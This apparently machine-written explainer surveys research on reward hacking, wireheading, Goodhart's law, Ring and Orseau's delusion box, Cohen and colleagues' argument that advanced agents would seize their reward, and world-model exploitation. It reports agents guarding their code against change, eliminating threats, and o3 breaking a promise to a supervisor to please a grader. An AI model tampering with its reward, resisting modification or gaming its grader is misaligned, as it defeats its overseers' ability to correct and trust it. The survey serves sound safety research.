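# AI systems that optimise internal objectives without external feedback

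## Objectives, proxies and outside feedback

A learning system optimises an internal objective without external feedback when it raises a score that it computes from its own predictions, grades or text, and nothing outside the system corrects it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a language model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school maths problems, with written-out reasoning switched off. The share of answers that the model marked correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was actually correct stayed at about 20%.

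Detachment means that an internal score keeps improving while the outside result it stands for does not. Research on it ranges from Ring and Orseau's 2011 thought experiment about an agent that can fake its own observations to training runs in 2026.

### How training raises a number

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, an engineer picks an objective, a quantity to increase or decrease, such as the probability the network gives to the right label on a set of photographs. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters in small steps. Each step calculates how much a slight change to each parameter would affect the objective, and in which direction, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that improves it. This is repeated, often many thousands of times. The procedure uses only the objective and not the engineer's reason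 for choosing it, so if wrong answers improve the objective, training pushes the network towards wrong answers.

The number a system optimises is nearly always a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this substitution happens twice. First, human wishes are too vague to write down as a function, so the objective misses part of the intent. Second, training uses only a finite sample of the world, so in practice it improves an estimate of the objective. The familiar result is overfitting, where a model gets better on the examples it trained on and worse on new ones. The usual precaution is to hold some examples back. These are the simplest case of an outside check, a measurement of the real result that training never uses. Zhou uses the term "hidden anchor" for such a check, and *Scaling Laws for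 Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "gold score".

In reinforcement learning, the objective is reward. An agent takes an action, the state of its environment changes, and a reward function returns a number. Training searches for the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, that earns the highest total reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would measure success at the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The agent learns only from the observed reward. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action, so the policy is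 the model's probability distribution over answers, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely.

Engineers often limit how far training can move a model from its old probability distribution over answers. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, averaged over the answers that the new model gives.

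KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · ln[new(y) / old(y)]

If a model starts by splitting its probability evenly between two answers and later splits it 90 to 10, its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.37. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is a multiple of this divergence. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains that the penalty helps keep the model from producing text that earns high reward but reads badly. The penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it doesn't measure whether any answer is right.

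### What counts as external

External feedback is a signal whose value does not depend only on the system's own parameters and outputs. The "system" must cover everything the training pipeline has learned, including any learned judge or simulator. Otherwise, anyone could satisfy the definition by calling one component the system and treating the rest as external.

A compiler's output counts as outside feedback on a program the model writes, because the rules of the programming language determine whether the program compiles, and changing the model's parameters does not change those rules. A thermometer reading also counts, as long as the system cannot tamper with the thermometer. A grade that the model gives its own answer does not count, because the model supplies both the answer and the standard.

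A second copy of the same model runs separately and may sometimes disagree with the original because of random sampling, but it has the same parameters and so tends to approve the original's mistakes. Using a different model does not guarantee independence either, since Zhou found that judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Independence is a matter of degree, and is best judged by how likely the signal is to be wrong in the same places as the system.

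External feedback doesn't have to come from a human. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares three common sources of reward for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A second method replaces the people with an AI judge, and the reward takes on that judge's blind spots. A third uses programs such as unit tests and maths checkers, so training can have plenty of external feedback without any human feedback. A frozen reward model, even one trained on many human judgments, keeps producing scores after people stop labelling, but without any new evidence from them.

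Human labels can also stop being independent of the system while people are still giving them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate a recommender whose suggestions change its user's preferences, so the system influences the standard it must meet. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that having a human in the reward loop gives an agent an incentive to coerce or harm that person, in a passage that *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) quotes.

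External feedback can also be incomplete. As Wang and colleagues note, a checker that reads only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same mark as a valid derivation. Such a checker is still a proxy, with the limited advantage that it rejects a wrong final answer even when the model is confident in it.

### Where the loop can close

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent takes control of the process that measures its reward. Model collapse is a loss of variety and accuracy in successive generations of models trained on model-generated data. These terms cover most, but not all, of the ways a system can cut itself off from outside correction.

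| Where the loop closes | What happens | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An agent chooses or fakes the observations that set its reward | Wireheading, and so reward hacking |
| World model | A planner finds actions that score well only in a simulation it has learned | Model exploitation; reward hacking if the simulated reward counts as the proxy |
| Representation | An encoder gives every input nearly the same internal code, so that its codes become easy to predict | Representation collapse; none of the three |
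| Judge | A model earns high marks for poor answers, from itself or from a fixed learned judge | Reward hacking; also wireheading if the model writes the mark |
| Training data | Each generation of a model learns from the output of the last | Model collapse |
| Learned goal | A network acquires a goal that fitted its training and parts from the objective elsewhere | None of the three by itself |

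A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Model exploitation occurs when a system finds behaviour that scores well in the world model because the model predicts its effects wrongly. An internal objective can also be very simple. An intrinsic reward, for example, is computed only from the system's own outputs or probabilities, such as its confidence in an answer or how often its answers agree.

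Two rows are kept separate from reward hacking, though they might seem to belong under it. The encoder has no agent collecting reward. Its training loss is a score too, but stretching the term to cover it would make the term much less useful. Goal misgeneralisation, the usual term for a system learning the wrong goal, can also differ from reward hacking, although Wang and colleagues list it among the near-synonyms. Once conditions change, a network with the wrong goal may score badly on the reward function itself, whereas a reward hacker scores well on it.

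Some papers also use "model collapse" for a single training run in which accuracy breaks down while an intrinsic reward rises. Here, "training collapse" refers to that event, and "model collapse" has only its generational meaning. The distinction matters for diagnosis because training collapse can happen without a succession of models.

### Competing definitions of wireheading

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in 1954, when Olds and Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. The rats pressed a button for stimulation until they forgot to eat and sleep. Writers on AI agree that AI systems can resemble these rats, but disagree about how far the resemblance goes.

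*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues study only tampering, which they divide into changing the reward function, through its code or the feedback that trains it, and corrupting the information that the function receives. They note that people sometimes reserve "wireheading" for changes to the function's code or output. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead centres its account of wireheading on self-delusion. In its model, the agent sees only r = d(ř), where ř is the true inner reward and d is any distortion the agent's actions have introduced. If the agent rewires its sensor to always report 1, d becomes a constant.

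*Defining AI wireheading* defines the term more broadly, as manipulating some narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal. Its example is a weather-controlling AI tasked with raising air pressure. The AI would be wireheading if it rewrote its reward counter, seized the world's barometers or built a small pressurised dome around each one. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a different kind of failure, because the change is on the same scale as the goal. According to the post, the definition has no sharp boundary, because the domes could grow and merge until they covered the planet.

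Self-grading language models are a borderline case of wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) includes them. In its set-up, a model writes an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. Whatever the quality of the answer, writing "1" earns more than honest grading whenever the honest grade would be below 1. The model controls how its reward is measured, so the term "wireheading" fits. It fits less well when a model learns to write wrong answers that a separate judging step accepts, since the judge still assigns the grade. But *Defining AI wireheading* also counts threatening the people who set the reward, and persuading a judge is not so far from threatening one. Africa and Ting argue that the label affects the remedy, since ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls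 for a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal at all.

### Goodhart's law and the best of a hundred

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Keith Hoskin reworked the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone cheating.

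In a simple case of the model that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse, each candidate answer has a true quality G, and the proxy scores it as M = G + E, where E is the proxy's error. G and E are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a system draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.414. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.508, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a consistent figure of 5.015, twice as much, for the average distance between the smallest and largest of 100 draws. The winner's proxy score therefore averages 1.414 × 2.508, or about 3.55. Since G and E have the same distribution and are added with equal weight, each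 accounts on average for half of any given total. The winner's score therefore averages only about 1.77 from true quality and another 1.77 from luck.

| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

With one candidate there is no selection, and the average error is zero. With more candidates the winning score tends to be higher, and a very high score usually combines high quality with a large positive error. Each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of error, so the gap between score and quality widens as selection gets stronger. With a noisier proxy, less of each extra point is quality. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 would score about 5.61 on average, with a true quality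 of about 1.12.

Quality still rises in these examples. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for this pattern, in which the goal keeps improving although the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top candidates. The pattern depends heavily on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a worse result for independent errors with a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. If the tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter, then as the proxy threshold rises, the expected quality of the candidates that pass it falls back towards the population average, because their high scores come almost entirely from error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that proxy and goal can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. For thick-tailed errors,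 they suggest that keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counter-productive even with a correlation as high as 0.99.

The problem is also worse in training than in the example, because the hundred candidates exist before anyone scores them, whereas an optimiser keeps moving towards whatever scores well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, in which the best-of-100 case is regressional Goodhart, the effect of an imperfect correlation. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the correlation held, and it is harder to foresee because behaviour there can change sharply. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal merely share a cause. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to favour length, and selecting on it then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial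 Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy.

The quantity to watch in all of these cases is the proxy gap, which is the internal score minus the outside check on the same scale. Wang and colleagues use the same term with the sign reversed. In Zhou's experiment, the gap was about 0.51 before training, since the model already accepted 72% of its answers when 21% were right, and it rose to about 0.74 afterwards. A gap at the start shows that the judge is bad, while growth in the gap shows detachment. If the two measures have no common scale, as with a reward in arbitrary units and a success rate, only their directions can be compared. The outside check also must not be used in training or selection. A developer who saves a hundred versions of a model and ships the one that does best on the check has turned the check into a proxy, and any noise in it will inflate the winner's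 score in the same way as the error E.

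## The delusion box: an agent that can choose its own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined four ideal agents that could edit their own observations before receiving them. They argued that three of the four would use this ability to raise their scores without achieving anything in the world.

### An agent that considers every possible world

The four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner. At the start, AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates its environment. It keeps a record of all its actions and observations, called the history. At each step, it discards every program that would have produced different observations. Each extra bit of length halves a surviving program's weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI uses these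 weights to calculate the probability of each possible next observation.

A utility function u assigns each history h a number from 0 to 1. The agent then compares actions by looking ahead:

value(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | h, a) · value(h, a, o), summed over every possible observation o

value(h) = w · u(h) + the highest value(h, a) of any action a

Here ρ is the agent's probability for an observation, and w sets how much utility counts at each point in the future. The first line averages over what might happen after an action. The second adds the present utility to the value of the best next action. No computer could run this calculation in full. Ring and Orseau use it because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so bad behaviour must come from the objective rather than poor planning.

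### What the box does

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation oₑ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ). Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any short-circuit that an agent might find in practice, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The reward is external feedback only until the agent reprograms the box, because the agent's own action then determines the reward's value.

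For the reward-seeking agent, each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and utility is that reward. It can program the box to report 1 at every step. Suppose that it gives the box's existence a probability P, and that it would earn an average reward r̄ by leaving the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

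P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be 67% sure that the box exists. With an average of 0.9, the threshold is 91%. An agent that does its job well therefore needs more evidence, but it never needs certainty as long as its average reward is below 1. The agent can find that evidence by exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like these, includes a grid where an agent that visits one special tile can replace all its future rewards with about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules.

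The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. This utility halves with each step of delay. Because the goal is defined by observations, the agent can program the box to display the shortest sequence that counts as success. If that takes 3 steps and the real route takes 10, faking success is worth trying once P exceeds 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8%).

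The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so an environment with a prior probability of one in a million takes about 20 mistakes to learn. Learning only that the box exists takes fewer mistakes, because many possible environments contain one. The agent can then set the box to show it a fixed sequence and make no further mistakes.

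These last two agents blind themselves, since their fake observations replace the real ones. The reward-seeking agent needs to fake only the reward and can keep receiving everything else. Ring and Orseau note that it is a poor match for a human drug user because it can still reason and perceive the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility depends on how many possible environments it has ruled out by some future date. It can learn that the box exists by experimenting with it, but after that the box's output reflects only the agent's own program. The agent learns more by looking at the world behind the box, which can still surprise it. Ring and Orseau argue only that the agent won't use the box consistently. Their argument is for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way.

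"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That conclusion seems premature. The agent learns, as it was designed to, but most people who build an agent want it to do something else.

### Guarding the box

The agents so far are immortal, so delusion cannot endanger them. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the world, which can read and rewrite it. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is intact and 0 otherwise.

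In a simplified case, the world can replace the reward-seeking agent only with a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and sets the box to output 0. The original agent always sets the box to output 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. This makes its utility function the same as the survival agent's. A deluded agent may therefore still act on the world a great deal, but only to prevent anyone from changing its code.

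The goal-seeking agent may first make sure it is safe before using the box, which it could do by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it cannot see danger while deluded and makes prediction errors whenever it looks at the real environment. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive, but it gains utility only from new observations.

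Concern for survival can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to this outcome, it never takes the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

### Scoring the model instead of the observations

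The obvious fix is to define utility over the state of the world. An agent cannot read that state directly, so *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed computing utility from a model of the world that the agent infers from its actions and observations. People seem to do something similar. Hibbard could not see his dogs while he was writing, but he could care about their happiness because his mental model had them resting in the kitchen.

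One of Hibbard's two examples shows how this changes the calculation. The world contains a true-or-false variable that holds its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it guesses the next value correctly. It can watch the variable through its sensor or override the sensor and choose what to see. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overrides the sensor permanently, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. An agent that scored 1 for matching what its sensor displayed would override it, since it could set the display to match every guess and average 1.

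The protection comes from the agent's need for information. In Hibbard's other example, the world follows a regular cycle with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step, so old observations gradually lose their value. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to observe. It would then have no reason either to delude itself or to keep its sensors accurate.

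The proposal also requires a utility function that refers to something in a model the agent has not yet learned. If the objective is "1 when John Smith is healthy", the agent needs a description that finds John Smith and his health among whatever variables its model turns out to contain. That description might match nothing or match the wrong thing. Hibbard gives examples of such agents avoiding delusion, but no general proof that they do.

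He does prove that an agent that changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement will not rewrite its own utility function. The proof assumes that the world cannot read or alter the agent's program, an assumption Ring and Orseau drop in the second half of their paper.

### Restricting which actions the agent may take

Rewards let people guide an agent without writing down exactly what they want. Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep this convenience, so in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* they proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function.

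Treating reward as evidence of what people want doesn't, on its own, stop an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose a chess agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that people want it to avoid losing, in which case a loss is worth −1, and a one-third chance that they want it to lose, in which case a loss is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the theory that people wanted a loss, so the agent would become certain of that theory. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter show that, in general, this unrestricted agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward-seeking agent would.

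Their solution compares two of the agent's own predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show reward r in state s, including the effect of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of s, given the agent's current beliefs about what people want. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every possible reward r and every state s to which the action might lead. With the sensor jammed, B gives a reward of 1 after a loss a probability of 1, while C gives it one third. The rule therefore excludes the plan. Losing without tampering is worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

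Under this rule the observed reward drops out of the calculation, and the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over states s and utility functions u

The agent therefore gains nothing by manipulating the evidence, but it can still learn from the reward it receives. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

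Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a toy world with 20 states, which combined five real situations with four sensor settings: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The ordinary agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3, the highest possible reward. In most versions of the experiment, the rule allowed the other agent to choose only states with accurate sensors. That agent formed its beliefs about utility using two states that the designers had guaranteed to be free of delusion.

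That guarantee is a significant assumption. B and C have to agree whenever the sensor works properly, or the rule will block honest actions too. The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. The rule also allows some delusions. If every candidate utility function gives a state 0, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. The paper relies on the agent having no incentive to break its sensor, and assumes the agent won't break it by accident.

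### When the agent's model is wrong

Both repairs depend on the accuracy of the agent's model. Hibbard's utility function refers to a variable inside the model, so if the model wrongly shows John Smith in good health, the agent still gets its utility when he is ill. Everitt and Hutter's rule can block a delusion only if the agent predicts it. If an action will damage the sensor but the agent's model treats it as harmless, B and C agree and the agent may take the action.

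Ring and Orseau's agents should eventually learn accurate models, because they consider every computable environment. Real systems have no such guarantee, and agents that plan inside learned simulations often exploit those simulations' errors.

Even a model that predicts every observation correctly can leave the goal unclear. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never separate the message from what it refers to. Suppose people send a high reward whenever a room is clean. The agent could hypothesise that the goal is a clean room or that the goal is the arrival of the reward signal, and both hypotheses fit all the rewards it has received so far. It can test them by interfering with the signal. If a high reward then arrives while the room is dirty, the result supports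 the second hypothesis.

Everitt and Hutter noticed a version of this problem in 2016. In an appendix, they describe a utility function that equals the observed reward, and is therefore always consistent with the evidence, whether or not the sensor is accurate. If the agent's candidate utility functions include this one, their rule may not prevent wireheading. They suggest that giving it a low enough prior probability might be sufficient, but it is unclear whether an advanced agent would consider it so unlikely.

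Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns agents that plan over the long term in an unfamiliar environment, and it rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on them rationally.
- It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
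- Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to take control of its reward, and the last two concern whether it would succeed if people tried to stop it. The assumption about bias looks weakest for narrow systems. If an agent has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer, a memory cell and a world outside the game. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that works in the physical world and has a detailed model of it.

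The assumption that an agent loses little by running tests suggests a possible safeguard called myopia, which gives the agent a short planning horizon. An hour-long experiment takes up almost none of the time an agent has if it is planning for a decade, but may take up too much if it is planning for a day. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia and several other approaches, including training an agent to imitate people, and have concerns about each.

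### Whether trained networks seek reward

All of these arguments concern an agent that compares actions by their expected utility. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not usually produce an agent that pursues reward. Turner accepts that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", barring something like a constant reward function, but doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

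The argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used algorithm PPO. These methods adjust a network's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. The network doesn't need to represent reward. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to that action, which are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. It may have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

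Turner rejects the objection that training selects for networks that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced animals that mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

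Turner also argues that the mathematical guarantees of optimal behaviour don't apply, because they require the agent to try everything, and a real-world agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Ring and Orseau's agent doesn't have to find the box by chance, since they assume it has already explored enough to know about it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on the post that a network with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. He thought incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

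Steve Byrnes disagreed, arguing that the order of events matters. If reward and task success coincide early in training, the agent may come to value either or both. An agent that already values the task and understands its situation might avoid trying the button, so training would never reinforce pressing it. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is less plausible when reward and task success constantly differ slightly. An AI trained on human ratings can nearly always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like.

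Some tasks also seem to require attention to reward. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to use its score to work out what counts as success, and then act to increase that score. A policy-gradient method could train a network to do this internally, even though the method itself involves no planning. So Turner's claim could still be wrong even if it is limited to such methods.

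Turner has since abandoned one supporting argument, that reward could not become an agent's main goal early in training because the agent would not yet have a concept of reward. Language models learn about reward from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

Recent experiments on language models support Turner's critics to some extent. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on synthetic documents with different claims about what its grader rewarded, then compared how the copies behaved. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader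 that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. A model that pursued only task completion, or only promise-keeping, should have behaved the same way in both cases.

The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. It was also stronger in a model deliberately trained to reward hack, where the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33% to 86%.

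This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader can drive a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show why. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified. The promise test also doesn't show that a model is a reward optimiser as Turner defines it, an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. When the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, wanting reward and wanting to complete the task led to the same choice. A researcher commenting in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the description of o3 as simply a reward-seeker, and says of its motives that "we can't tell what it is". The self-grading models that Africa and Ting tested are closer to the delusion box.

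Ring and Orseau's argument is convincing for an agent that chooses actions by their predicted reward, knows that it can alter the signal and correctly predicts the result. It leaves open whether training produces such an agent, and whether a trained agent might short-circuit its reward for some other reason. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives an example of the latter. Its small agents, trained with PPO, received an internal reward for relieving their needs, with a provable cap on the total they could earn from it. In both tasks the agents relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task, even though solving it was the reward-maximising strategy in every setting the researchers checked.

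## Agents trained inside a simulation they learned

An agent that trains entirely in a simulation generated by a neural network can train on false observations without tampering with its sensors. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way to play a level of the video game Doom. The agent found a way to make fireballs disappear in the simulation, which is impossible in the real game.

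### The Doom agent

In this level, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, capped at 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

The system has three parts. An encoder compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, uses those numbers and the agent's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player will die. A controller picks each action using the current 64 numbers and the recurrent network's memory. The controller has 1,088 parameters, while the other two parts have about 6.1 million between them.

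Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the encoder and the recurrent network on them. They did not use the real game for any further training. The recurrent network generated imaginary games one step at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the controller that survived longest in them. The recordings gave the recurrent network external feedback, but the controller's score came entirely from the network's predictions.

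In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball started to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually work by reaching situations unlike the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. The controller could also read the network's memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. This made it easier to find movements that manipulated the simulation.

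### Why added randomness helped

The recurrent network predicts a probability distribution over what might happen next, and the simulation samples from it. A setting called temperature controls how random the samples are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each on 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
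| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play averaged 210 in the real game, and the best score on the public leaderboard was 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the agent got a nearly perfect score in simulation but did no better than random play in the real game.

The result at a temperature of 0.10 occurs because the monsters in the simulation never shoot, whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to learn to dodge. The network's distribution combines several bell curves so that it can represent either-or events, such as a monster firing or not firing. At such a low temperature, the simulation never switches to the curve in which a fireball appears.

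Randomness also makes a working simulation harder to exploit. A trick that depends on the network responding in one exact way will often fail if the response varies. But too much randomness makes the simulation too hard to learn from, which may be why the real score fell again at 1.30.

The simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they gave no reason to choose 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting only by testing controllers in the real game. The score of 1,092 is slightly inflated because it is the highest of five noisy results, but the noise is far too small to explain the rise from 193.

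### How errors build up

A rollout is a sequence of predicted steps, each starting from the one before. If a simulation has a 1% chance of departing from reality at each step and never recovers once it does, the chance that it still matches reality after 100 steps is about 37%.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how much such errors can distort a policy's value. The value J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, with rewards t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so distant rewards count for less. The effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

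Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, meaning the largest amount of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states after any action in any state. If each reward is between 0 and 1, and the model has the right reward function, then every policy satisfies

|J_real(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ h(h − 1)δ / [1 + (h − 1)δ]

The worst one-step error limits how far a policy's simulated value can differ from its real value, and while that error is small, the limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon. With a worst error of 0.1%, the simulated value can be off by up to 0.09 at a horizon of 10 and by up to 9 at a horizon of 100, although the highest possible value rises only tenfold, from 10 to 100. This version of the lemma comes from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), in which Lobel and Parr proved that no smaller limit holds in general. They found that the original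 lemma was too loose to provide any information at many of the discount factors researchers use.

### Short rollouts, ensembles and pessimism

The most direct remedy is to keep rollouts short, so that errors have little time to accumulate. Model-based policy optimization, a 2019 method that Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues discuss in *On Training in Imagination* (2026), adds short simulated rollouts to an agent's training. But a short rollout doesn't show what happens after it ends, so many systems add a learned estimate of all later reward, which can also be wrong.

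The same method uses an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so disagreement is a warning that the simulation may be unreliable. Checking for disagreement doesn't catch errors that all the models share.

Pessimistic methods discourage an agent from relying on uncertain predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three. MOPO lowers the predicted return, or total reward, where an ensemble's predictions differ. MOReL stops a rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO adjusts the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty directly. All three make the agent more cautious, so it may miss unfamiliar actions that would have worked.

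*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) gives mixed evidence on pessimism. Its planner controls simulated robots. At each step, it takes five possible action sequences from a policy network and adjusts each one to increase the return that a world model predicts. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The planner subtracts a penalty when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree.

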